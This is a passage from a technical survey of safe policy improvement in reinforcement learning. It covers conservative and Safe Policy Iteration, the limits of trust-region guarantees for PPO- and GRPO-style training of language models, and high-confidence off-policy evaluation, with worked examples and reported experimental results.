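The difference between the two methods grows as learning proceeds. When the current policy is close to its target, D and S are small, so Safe Policy Iteration can take a full step of 1 and finish. Conservative policy iteration always takes a step smaller than 1, so it converges to the best policy only in the limit.

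Metelli and colleagues tested the methods on a chain of 50 states, with γ = 0.9 and exact values. The agent tries to move left or right, goes the wrong way one time in ten, and earns a reward only in two states, each a quarter of the way from one end. The version of Safe Policy Iteration with a single α reached the optimal policy in 44 updates. A version with a separate α for each state needed more than 100 because its bound is looser. With that looser bound, the single-α version needed almost 300. Ordinary policy iteration needed one update. It never makes the policy worse when values are exact, so this experiment shows how much the cautious updates slow learning but can't show their benefits.

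A four-state chain with estimated values, γ = 0.5 and an accuracy setting of 0.05 shows the drawbacks more clearly. Performance is unnormalised, the optimum is 1.8, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Updates | Final performance | Transitions per update | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.59 | 1.9 million | 507 million |
| Safe Policy Iteration, single α | 16.5 | 1.60 | 1.9 million | 32 million |
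| Safe Policy Iteration, one α per state | 15 | 1.80 | 13.3 million | 199 million |

The tighter bound cut the data needed by a factor of 16, but 32 million transitions is still a lot for a problem with four states and two actions. Both single-α methods also stopped well short of the optimum. Coarser accuracy settings reduced the data needed per update but led to even worse policies, except in the per-state version, which reached the optimum every time.

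Caution helped when the value estimates were systematically wrong. On a four-state chain with a poor choice of features, ordinary policy iteration oscillated between two equally bad policies, while both forms of Safe Policy Iteration found the optimum. In a simplified game of Blackjack with 260 states, Metelli and colleagues allowed the algorithms to choose their targets from only three policies. Ordinary policy iteration oscillated among the three, while conservative policy iteration and single-α Safe Policy Iteration settled on mixtures of them. The versions with separate weights for each state, or for each action in each state, learned faster and found policies that no such mixture could represent. These results come from five runs, and Metelli and colleagues set γ to 0.8 to reduce the methods' excessive caution.

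### Choosing the step size and the amount of data together

Mixtures are awkward for a robot arm or any other system with continuous actions, where designers usually adjust the parameters θ of a single policy. Safe Policy Gradient, by Papini and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to gradient steps. It relies on a constant L that limits how quickly the gradient of J can change as the parameters move. For any change Δ in the parameters,

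J(θ+Δ) ≥ J(θ) + Δ·∇J(θ) − (L/2)‖Δ‖²,

with J unnormalised. The middle term is the improvement that the gradient predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can take away. With an exact gradient, a step size of 1/L guarantees a gain of ‖∇J(θ)‖²/2L.

A real learner only has an estimate ĝ of the gradient, so it also has to decide how many trajectories to collect. Safe Policy Gradient keeps collecting them until, with high probability, the error in ĝ is at most half the length of ĝ. The improvement predicted by the true gradient is then at least half the improvement predicted by ĝ. A step size of 1/(2L) guarantees a gain of at least ‖ĝ‖²/(8L), and 1/L is the largest step size for which the method can rule out a loss.

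The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so when the gradient becomes half as long, the learner needs about four times as many. Early updates therefore need relatively few trajectories, and later ones need steadily more as the policy approaches an optimum. To keep the total failure probability at or below δ, update k is allowed a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)). These allowances add up to no more than δ however long training lasts, and the smaller ones again require only a little more data.

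Papini and colleagues tested Safe Policy Gradient on a one-dimensional linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the agent steers a single number towards a target with little effort. They used episodes of 10 steps, γ = 0.9 and a total failure probability of 0.05. L was about 200, so the step size was about 0.0025. Expected performance on this task has an exact formula, so they could check every update without sampling noise. Over five runs, performance never fell with either Safe Policy Gradient or their 2017 method. Safe Policy Gradient learned faster because its steps were more than 100 times larger in most updates, although it usually collected more trajectories per update. Doubling the step size to 1/L sped up early learning but led to lower performance in the long run.

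The guarantee covers policies with fixed features and either Gaussian noise or softmax action probabilities. Papini and colleagues offer only preliminary results for neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't cover most modern applications.

### When the values come from an approximator

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the guarantees of conservative and Safe Policy Iteration depend on accurate values for almost every action in every state. This objection is fair for any implementation that takes its advantages from a fitted value function, but less so for the original algorithm, which estimates 𝔸 from fresh trajectories and uses the approximator only to suggest candidates. Collecting those trajectories takes a lot of interaction with the environment, which a guarantee that works with fitted values would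 avoid.

Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration, changes how the learner evaluates a policy. Ordinary methods look for the approximate values closest to the true ones, which may be too high in some states and too low in others. Reliable Policy Iteration looks for a function f that satisfies

f_k ≤ f ≤ T_k f

for every state and action. T_k f is the one-step lookahead, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value that f gives to the next state and the current policy's action there. If f is no higher than its own lookahead, repeating the lookahead can only raise it, and the repetition converges to the true values. So f can never be an overestimate. The other inequality prevents the new estimate from falling below the previous one, f_k. Among the functions that meet both conditions, the learner picks the one farthest from f_k and then makes an ordinary greedy update.

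The estimates therefore never decrease, and each is a lower bound on its policy's true value. True performance may still fall. If the estimate is 6 and the policy earns 9, the next policy might earn 7. This guarantee is weaker than monotonic improvement and closer to baseline safety with a floor that rises during training. The conservative variant replaces the greedy update with a mixture and adds a bound on the improvement at each step, but that improvement is also relative to the estimate, not the policy's true performance. Both results require an exact lookahead, so the learner must know the transition probabilities.

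Eshwar and colleagues first tested the methods on an inventory problem with 50 stock levels and 50 possible orders, where 75 random features represented 2,500 values. Over 100 runs, Reliable Policy Iteration had the best average final performance and learned fastest. Its conservative variant was competitive but varied more from run to run. Conservative and Safe Policy Iteration often estimated values very accurately but produced worse policies. Reliable Policy Iteration also did best on a 50-state chain over 25 runs, although the published results are for the best of ten random feature sets.

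For simulated robots, Eshwar and colleagues built the inequalities into DDPG, a standard deep learning method for continuous control, as a penalty on the value network. They ran each version five times, and these are the final returns with standard deviations for three of the five tasks:

| Task | DDPG | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 565 ± 65 | 632 ± 50 |
| Walker2d | 200 ± 34 | 320 ± 17 |
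| Ant | 183 ± 8 | 208 ± 74 |

Only the improvement on Walker2d is large compared with the variation between runs. The methods performed similarly on the two simpler tasks. The theorems don't apply here because a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. The estimates did sometimes exceed the true returns early in training.

### The cost in data

The most serious objection to these algorithms is that they may need too much data to be useful. Thomas and colleagues found in 2015 that conservative policy iteration did not change the policy on a small gridworld within the range they plotted. The reason is how much data each update needs. With two actions, R = 1, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error bound that Kakade and Langford use requires about 360,000 trajectories before each update, and there may be up to 7,200 updates. Papini and colleagues likewise say that their guarantee makes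 convergence slow, even on small problems.

Tighter bounds can remove some of this waste. Safe Policy Iteration saved a factor of 16 on the four-state chain, and Papini and colleagues list further refinements, such as a smaller L and error bounds that adapt to the observed variance. But tighter bounds can't help in the depot example, where Kakade and Langford's bound is already exact and even the best possible mixture gains only 0.019. A learner can take larger steps only if it knows something more about the problem.

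The other option is to keep the small steps and give up the proof. On the four-state chain with poor features, conservative policy iteration with a fixed α of 0.5 reached the optimum very quickly and without oscillating. But Metelli and colleagues had to try several values of α first, and on a real machine each failed trial could do the damage that the guarantee is supposed to prevent. They also had to abandon the theoretical sample sizes on a five-by-five grid, because the number of possible policies made them impractical. Trust-region methods such as TRPO and PPO, which don't compute the exact safe step, are the best-known compromise of this kind.

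The guarantees are thus hardest to obtain when they matter most, which is when an engineer has no good simulator. Every trajectory then takes time on a real machine, and a bad update may be dangerous. An engineer with a good simulator can collect millions of trajectories but has little reason to fear a bad update.

### Room to explore

A learner that must never get worse has little freedom to explore. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two actions lead away from the goal and only one leads towards it. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal for the first time. Until then, its estimated gradient is zero, so it finds no improvement to make. The learner can therefore meet this definition of safety by keeping its first policy forever, without learning anything.

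Their own solution is the restart distribution. If some trajectories begin near the goal, the learner can discover the reward without first finding its way there. They also suggest including the agent's usual starting states in the distribution, so that performance from those states might improve too. This works only if the designer can choose where the learner starts.

A second solution is to allow bounded worsening. Papini's exploration budget lets an update lower performance by a set amount, and Papini and colleagues propose a version that they call a milestone constraint:

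J(π_{k+1}) ≥ λ × max{J(π₁), …, J(π_k)}.

Setting λ = 1 gives monotonic improvement, while a smaller λ permits temporary drops in return. Suppose returns are positive, λ = 0.9 and the best policy so far earned 10. Each new policy must then earn at least 9, and this minimum rises only when a policy earns more than 10. Because the minimum never falls, repeated drops cannot accumulate as they can when each policy is compared with the previous one.

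Papini and colleagues tried three values of λ on a simulated cart balancing a pole, and the looser constraints led to faster learning. An unconstrained learner with the same step size and a fixed batch of 100 trajectories also showed no significant drops in performance. They take this as a sign that their settings were still too cautious. The lack of drops also means the experiment can't show how well the constraint prevents harmful updates.

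The learner can also change the safe step size by adjusting how randomly it acts. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, L is proportional to 1/σ². In the linear-quadratic problem, σ was 1 and the safe step size was 0.0025. The safe step would be four times smaller at σ = 0.5 and four times larger at σ = 2. Random actions usually reduce reward, so a learner that must improve at every update tends to reduce σ, which makes its later steps smaller. Raising σ allows larger steps later, but performance may drop at first. Strict monotonic improvement forbids that drop, though a budget for worsening allows it. Papini and colleagues studied Gaussian policies with an adaptive standard deviation in 2020 and listed the trade-off between safety, efficiency and exploration as a problem for future work.

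## Do trust-region methods guarantee improvement in practice?

Conservative policy iteration guarantees improvement only for mixtures of an old policy and a target policy, which are awkward to build from neural networks. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies and used it to develop Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Its simpler descendants, PPO and GRPO, became the standard methods for reinforcement learning on language models. Researchers still justify all three methods by the same theorem, but none follows it exactly.

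### The bound

Performance and advantages are unnormalised in this section. For any old policy π and new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 𝔸/(1−γ) − (4γA_max/(1−γ)²) × D_max².

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem in this form. 𝔸 is again the policy advantage. A_max is the size of the largest advantage anywhere, and D_max is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

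The first term is the gain predicted without accounting for the different states π′ will visit, and the second is a penalty for that omission. A learner that maximises the whole right-hand side cannot get worse. Keeping the old policy makes both terms zero, so the maximum is at least zero, and the true change is at least as large as the maximum.

In the depot example, moving a fraction α of the way to the new policy gives a predicted gain of 10α and a penalty of 360α². The best step is α = 0.014, half the step that Safe Policy Iteration allowed, and it raises performance from 8 to 8.11.

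D_max is the practical difficulty, because a learner cannot measure how much its policy has changed in states it has never seen. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with an average:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 𝔸/(1−γ) − (2γG/(1−γ)²) × D_avg.

D_avg is the total variation distance between π and π′, averaged over the states that π visits. The learner can estimate it from its own data. G is the largest absolute expected advantage of π′ in any state. The proof shows that the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions of visited states is at most γ/(1−γ) times D_avg. In the depot example, G and D_avg both equal α, so the penalty is 180α², half of TRPO's.

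G still contains a maximum over all states and changes with every candidate policy, so Achiam's algorithm replaces it with A_max. This makes the bound useless for most problems. The penalty and the predicted gain are now both proportional to the size of the change. In the depot example, the gain is 10α and the penalty is 180α, so the learner never changes its policy. The same happens in any problem where γ is above 0.5, because a change of D_avg can raise 𝔸 by at most 2A_max × D_avg, and the penalty on the same scale is γ/(1−γ) times that amount. Achiam recognises that a worst-case value may be too conservative and suggests a heuristic one, at the risk of a drop in performance.

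### From theorem to algorithm

Practical methods take larger steps by giving up parts of the theorem.

| Method | What changes | What the guarantee loses |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | A fixed radius replaces the penalty | Assurance that the gain outweighs the possible loss |
| TRPO | The average divergence replaces the largest | Control over states the policy rarely visits |
| TRPO | Estimates replace exact advantages | A known limit on the error in the predicted gain |
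| PPO | Clipping replaces the radius | Any firm limit on how far the policy moves |
| GRPO | Comparison within a group of responses replaces learned values | Separate advantages for separate actions |

TRPO maximises the predicted gain subject to a fixed limit η on the average KL divergence. Achiam justifies this with the average-divergence bound, which caps the performance one update can lose at √(2η) × γG/(1−γ)². With η = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and G = 1, the cap is about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, performance can never exceed 100, so the bound does not rule out any possible loss.

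Averaging the KL divergence over states also hides large policy changes in rare states. If a robot reaches the top of a staircase on one step in a thousand, a KL divergence of 5 there adds only 0.005 to the average. Using estimated advantages adds a further penalty to the guarantee. In Achiam's version, this penalty depends on the largest error in each state, which the learner can't calculate without knowing the true advantages.

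PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, dates from 2017 and drops the explicit constraint. For each recorded action, it computes the importance ratio r and an estimated advantage A, and then maximises the smaller of

rA and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A.

The clip function replaces the ratio r with the nearest end of the range if r is outside it. Once a good action is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely does not increase the objective, so the action no longer affects the update. The same applies to a bad action once it is less than 0.8 times as likely as before. But PPO does not pull a ratio back once it has left the range, and updates for other actions can push it further out because they all change the same network.

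The total variation distance in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions, where r is an action's new probability divided by its old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that PPO checks only one random term of this average. This matters for language models, whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) from a very large vocabulary. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks any further rise, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows it, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. The other tokens have together become 20 times likelier, but the old policy chose one of them only once in a hundred times, so the change rarely shows up in the data.

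In theory, clipping can enforce a trust region exactly. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, construct a clipping rule that gives the same updates as a sample-based version of TRPO. All the recorded actions in a state share one allowance for change, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others. PPO gives each action a separate allowance, and the user sets its size.

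Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but does not learn a value function. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and in the simplest version, every token's advantage is its response's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each token in the correct answers gets +0.75 and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.25. A wrong answer may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, but all ten steps get the same score. On average, these scores still move the policy in the right direction, but they are far from the exact advantages in the theorem.

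Researchers doubted PPO's trust region well before PPO was widely used on language models. In 2018, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues reported that PPO's ratios regularly went beyond the clipping range in tests on simulated robots. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), the same group compared PPO and TRPO with and without details of PPO's standard code, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. Those details explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. PPO with the details but no clipping did better than PPO with clipping but without the details. Good results with PPO are therefore weak evidence that clipping keeps the policy in a trust region.

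### Why long responses make the bound weaker

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In mathematics or programming, the reward usually comes only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a correct answer that takes 1,000 tokens would be discounted to about 0.00004, so researchers train with γ = 1.

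The classical bound breaks down at γ = 1 because it divides by (1−γ)². Li, Tsu and colleagues calculate that TRPO's penalty keeps each update within a radius of (1−γ)/(8γ). This radius is 0.014 at γ = 0.9, which matches the best step in the depot example, and about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 it is zero, so the theorem doesn't allow any change to the policy. For comparison, PPO's usual range would permit a total variation distance of 0.1 even if every ratio stayed inside it. Li, Tsu and colleagues conclude that users have to tune the radius themselves.

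A limit on the length of the response makes the penalty finite again. For responses of at most T tokens and rewards no larger than R_max in size, Qi and colleagues prove that

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L − 2R_max × T(T−1) × D_max²,

where L is the predicted gain. The square of T appears because each token adds an error, and that error grows with the number of earlier tokens that might have been different. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the penalty by about 10,000. With a maximum reward of 1, the penalty stays below 1 only if D_max is below 0.007 for the shorter response and 0.00007 for the longer one.

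Qi and colleagues also derive a version without the square:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L − 4R_max × D_sum,

where D_sum is the expected total of the per-token distances over a response. They describe it as tighter for long responses, which is true, but it can never confirm an improvement. L is itself at most 2R_max × D_sum, so the right-hand side is never above zero. Like Achiam's simplified bound, it sets a penalty proportional to the change against a gain that grows no faster.

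Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the bound small enough to use. For a response of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in the predicted gain, on a task where the largest reward is 1. They tighten it using the fact that KL divergences add up along a sequence, while total variation grows only with the square root of their sum. Over 4,096 tokens, this limits the total variation between the two policies' distributions over responses to 0.45. Adding up the per-token distances would give a limit of 29, although total variation can never exceed 1.

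Li, Liu and colleagues' best bound also uses the divergence between whole responses. If that divergence is 0.05 in total variation, the possible error falls from 1,677 to 4.1. They call the resulting guarantee "non-vacuous", but this example doesn't support that description. The theorem would guarantee improvement only if the predicted gain exceeded 4.1, and no policy can gain more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With those rewards, a total variation of 0.05 between two policies' responses limits the change in performance to 0.05 in either direction, so the possible error is about 80 times the largest possible change.

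### Which copy of the model has to improve?

The theorem compares the policy that collected the data with the policy after the update. Large training systems complicate this comparison because they run two copies of the model, one to generate text as fast as possible and one to compute the updates. Even with identical weights, the copies give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. The differences can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding error may change which sub-networks are used. The generating copy may also be several updates behind.

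Qi and colleagues tested whether it matters which copy of the model the trust region is measured from. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach a score of 100 per cent. Two methods with no trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate, and so did a method that measured its trust region from the training copy's probabilities. Their own method measures from the generating copy and reached nearly perfect scores, but it also collapsed when they changed only the copy it measured from.

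At most 0.5 per cent of updates caused the instability. These updates lowered the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 0.5. Blocking just these kept training stable, but blocking only reductions of more than 0.8 did not. This is good evidence that a trust region helps and that the copy of the model that generates the answers is the right reference, but it comes from a small model on problems chosen for the test.

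Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, go further and argue that the generating copy is the one that has to improve, since it is the one that people will use. They split its change in performance into three parts:

J(gen_new) − J(gen_old) = [J(gen_new) − J(train_new)] + [J(train_new) − J(train_old)] + [J(train_old) − J(gen_old)].

Suppose an update raises the training copy's success rate from 60 to 63 per cent, while the generating copy's falls from 59 to 57. The generating copy's change of −2 points is the sum of −6 (the gap between the copies after the update), +3 (the training copy's gain) and +1 (the gap before the update). An algorithm that monitors only the training copy would record a 3-point improvement.

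Liang and colleagues' method corrects each update for the existing difference between the copies, then loads the new weights into the generating copy and has it answer some validation problems. If the training copy favours the good answers clearly more than the generating copy does, the gain may not have carried over to the generating copy, and the system restores the previous weights. The test addresses only the first of the three parts, and they say it does not formally guarantee monotonic improvement.

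They tested the method with text generation in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes the mismatch larger than usual. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GRPO with a falling learning rate | 65.7% | 52.2% |
| Corrected updates with rollback | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The gains in accuracy are modest, but only the method with rollback avoided a later collapse or sharp decline. The number of updates rejected doesn't explain this. In a comparison on the larger model, a control that rejected 67 per cent of updates at random still collapsed, while training stayed stable with the validation test, which rejected 53.5 per cent. Without the corrected updates, however, the validation test gave an average of 62.8 per cent, below plain GRPO, so rejection alone did little to improve the model.

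### New trust regions for language models

Developers still use different forms of clipping. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *EPIC* that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token separately, as GRPO does, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, which clips a single average ratio for the whole response. Recent proposals differ mainly in what they measure and how much of a response they discard.

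DPPO, proposed by Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's structure but blocks an update only when the probability distribution itself has moved too far. To save memory, it usually measures the change in the sampled token's probability, |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|, which never exceeds the total variation distance. A rare token can then become 100 times more likely without DPPO blocking it, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as a change of 0.19. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1 and a small model learned considerably faster, which supports the idea that PPO restricts rare tokens too much.

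In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached better final scores on competition mathematics. DPPO's training stayed stable in all five, while GRPO's collapsed in one. A version of DPPO that tracked the 20 most likely tokens gave similar results, so the measure that needs less computation seems to be enough. But like PPO, DPPO only blocks updates that would move the policy further away, and doesn't bring back a policy that has already moved too far.

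Trust Region Masking, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues, discards an entire response if the KL divergence between the two policies exceeds a limit at any token. They discard the whole response because an early deviation changes the context for every later token. Ignoring only the token over the limit wouldn't correct this, and it would leave the two policies as far apart as before. A long response is more likely to contain a token over the limit, so the method tends to discard long chains of reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

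In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems. PPO's clipping led to a larger mismatch between the two copies of the model than weighting by importance ratios alone. Training stayed stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence, and also with a limit of 0.001 on the average divergence. When the limits were doubled, neither was enough by itself, but using both kept training stable. This suggests that isolated outliers and gradual drift are different problems.

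EPIC removes the approximation from the predicted gain altogether. For a response of up to T tokens, Li, Wu and colleagues show that

J(π′) − J(π) = E[w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_T A_T],

where the expectation is over responses from the old policy. A_t is the exact advantage of token t, and w_t is the product of the importance ratios of all tokens up to and including t. This product corrects for the chance of reaching that point in the text as well as for the choice of token. Since the formula is an equality, the learner needs no penalty for visiting different states, and any policy that makes the right-hand side positive is an improvement.

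The quantity in the equality is hard to estimate. If every ratio is 1.01, the product after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 0.99, it is 0.00004, so a few responses would dominate any average. EPIC therefore takes the t-th root of the product, which brings these values back to 1.01 and 0.99, and clips the result. It also uses GRPO's single advantage for the whole response. These changes make the method practical, but it no longer maximises the quantity in the equality.

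Li, Wu and colleagues tested EPIC on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using each batch of responses for eight updates so that the data became increasingly out of date. Over three runs, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 39.3 per cent for EPIC, 32.8 for GSPO and 28.7 for GRPO. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same benchmarks, which inflates every figure. EPIC's lead over GRPO is probably too large for this to explain. But because the experiment measured accuracy only at the best checkpoint, it doesn't show whether each update was an improvement.

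### Which proofs hold at scale?

None of this work proves that updates to a large language model improve it under conditions that its developers can meet. The theorems of Schulman, Achiam, Qi, Cai and their colleagues hold when the advantages are exact and the policy changes are small enough. In practice, the advantages are rough estimates and the changes are far too large. Cai and colleagues extend TRPO's bound from total variation and KL to a family of divergences, but they keep the discounted form, whose penalty is infinite at γ = 1. Their best algorithm's average score was 50 per cent higher than standard GRPO's in mathematics and 14 per cent higher in programming, so the theory helped them find a better clipping rule even though its guarantee did not apply.

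Li, Liu and colleagues come closest to a guarantee for long responses, but their bound requires the limit on divergence to hold in every context the model could reach, not just the sampled ones. Masking would then have nothing to discard, so the bound is valid only when masking is unnecessary. They therefore use the share of accepted responses to test the condition and recommend keeping that share above 70 per cent. Even a share of 100 per cent would not prove that the limit holds everywhere, because a context that occurs once in a million responses will probably not appear in a batch of a few hundred.

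The limits in their experiments are also much looser than those in their worked example. The example assumes a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, but the stable runs allowed 0.05. For 4,096 tokens, that limit alone permits an error of about 2,600 in the predicted gain. They prove another bound that doesn't require the condition to hold everywhere, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the predicted gain. With 30 per cent rejected, the predicted gain would have to exceed 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the bound could guarantee any improvement.

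Developers could instead measure the generating copy before and after each update, which would require no theory about divergence but would require many answers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a success rate has risen from 50 to 51 per cent, they would need about 13,500 independent answers from each version, and the test would still miss half of such gains.

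## How can recorded data show that a new policy beats the baseline?

A company that already runs a trusted policy usually has records of the states, the actions and the rewards that followed. Running a new policy to find out whether it is better can be costly or dangerous if the policy turns out to be bad. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), therefore estimate a policy's performance from records of other policies, which is called off-policy evaluation.

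A learner can reweight the recorded trajectories to represent the new policy, or it can use the records to build a model of the environment and compare the policies in that model. Both methods aim for baseline safety with a failure probability δ. Returns lie between 0 and 1 in the discussion of reweighting, and J is unnormalised in the rest of this section.

### Reweighting whole trips

A trajectory contains many choices, so its weight is the product of their one-step importance ratios:

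w = [π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Multiplying the recorded return by w gives the importance-weighted return. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in w and the learner doesn't need to know them. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of J(π), provided that the baseline has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take.

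Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions on each trip, and the baseline chooses the corridor or the ramp with equal probability at both. The new policy takes the corridor with probability 0.8 at each junction, so the ratio of its probability to the baseline's is 1.6 for the corridor and 0.4 for the ramp. A trip earns a reward of 1 with no ramps, 0.5 with one and 0 with two.

| Route | Chance under the baseline | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
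|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, corridor | 0.25 | 2.56 | 1 | 2.56 |
| Corridor, ramp | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Ramp, corridor | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Ramp, ramp | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted returns average 0.8, which is the new policy's true performance. The baseline earns 0.5.

The estimate becomes less reliable as trips get longer. The average weight is always 1, but each extra junction multiplies the average squared weight by 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36. The variance of the weights is therefore 0.85 for two junctions, 21 for ten and 468 for twenty. With twenty junctions, a typical recorded trip has ten corridors and ten ramps, and its weight is only 0.01. The estimate depends mostly on trips with sixteen or more corridors, which make up one recorded trip in 170 and each have a weight of at least 47. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* notes that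 methods relying on these weights need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### From an estimate to a lower bound

An estimate of 0.8 proves little if luck could have produced it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh therefore calculate a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ. They replace every weighted return larger than some limit c with c itself, and then compute

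Ȳ − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)),

where n is the number of trajectories, and Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the clipped returns. No weighted return is negative, so clipping can only lower the average, and a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on J(π). A small c shrinks the last term but cuts off more of the large returns. The method sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose it.

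For the two-junction robot, we can set c to 2.56, the largest possible weighted return. With δ = 0.05 and a sample that matches the true mean and variance, the lower bound is 0.30 after 100 trips and 0.61 after 400. The estimate is 0.8 in both cases, but only the larger sample shows that the new policy beats the baseline's 0.5.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three researchers, compares this strict bound with two looser ones. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed, which becomes reasonable with enough data. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded returns and uses the spread of their averages. In the paper's terms, an algorithm is "safe" if its guarantee assumes only that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the agent may see only part of the state. It is "semi-safe" if it also needs an assumption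 that is false but reasonable, as the t-test and the bootstrap do.

The paper illustrates the difference with artificial data that, like weighted returns, occasionally include very large values. Each method was allowed an error rate of 5 per cent. The strict bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it wastes data. The t-test's error rate started well below 5 per cent and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5 per cent at every sample size.

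### One candidate, one test

A learner that tries thousands of policies on the same data will probably find one that looks good by luck. If it tests just two policies and accepts either, the chance of accepting a bad one can already reach 2δ. High Confidence Policy Improvement avoids this by testing only one:

1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
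3. It computes the candidate's lower bound from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the floor the user chose, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

Step 2 can use any learning method without affecting the guarantee. The paper's search selects the policy with the highest predicted performance among those expected to pass the test. With few trajectories, this search tends to overfit and produce candidates that fail. A second version therefore restricts the candidate to mixtures of the initial policy and another policy, and uses cross-validation to choose the maximum weight on the other policy. If that maximum is one half, an action with an initial probability of 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the candidate.

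Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They set the floor at the estimated performance of the initial policy and δ at 0.05. With the strict bound, 50 trajectories never led to a change of policy, but 900 were enough for a safe improvement. With cross-validation, 400 trajectories were enough.

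Their algorithm Daedalus repeats the procedure online. It keeps a list of the policies that have passed, runs the one with the highest predicted performance and adds the new trajectories to its data. Each time a new policy passes, Daedalus discards the old test set, because those data have influenced which policy runs next and therefore which data are used to train the next candidate. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the old test data, so it has much more data for each test, but the strict proof no longer applies after the first change of policy.

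With the bootstrap, Daedalus2 found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. It accepted a bad policy in less than 0.6 per cent of cases on Mountain Car, and never on a small gridworld or an advertising task that used a large company's data. These rates are far below the permitted 5 per cent, so reusing the test data did little harm on these three tasks. Collecting data while learning also helped. After 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, the semi-safe versions of Daedalus2 averaged between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the same tests applied once to a fixed dataset.

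The probability of accepting a bad policy accumulates over repeated tests. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* incorrectly states that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Adding the failure probabilities gives a limit of kδ, which for ten rounds with δ = 0.05 is 0.50 rather than 0.10. Thomas (2017) corrected the mistake in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* after a reader pointed it out. Thomas adds that the true limit may be lower. The formula for independent rounds, 1 − (1−δ)ᵏ, has not been proven to hold here because the rounds share training data.

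All these guarantees also assume that the environment stays the same. Companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because visitors' behaviour changes, and for them the guarantees are only approximate.

### Making safety the designer's job

High Confidence Policy Improvement protects against only one kind of harm, a low return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the approach to any harm that a user can measure. They require an algorithm a, given random data D, to satisfy

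Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ,

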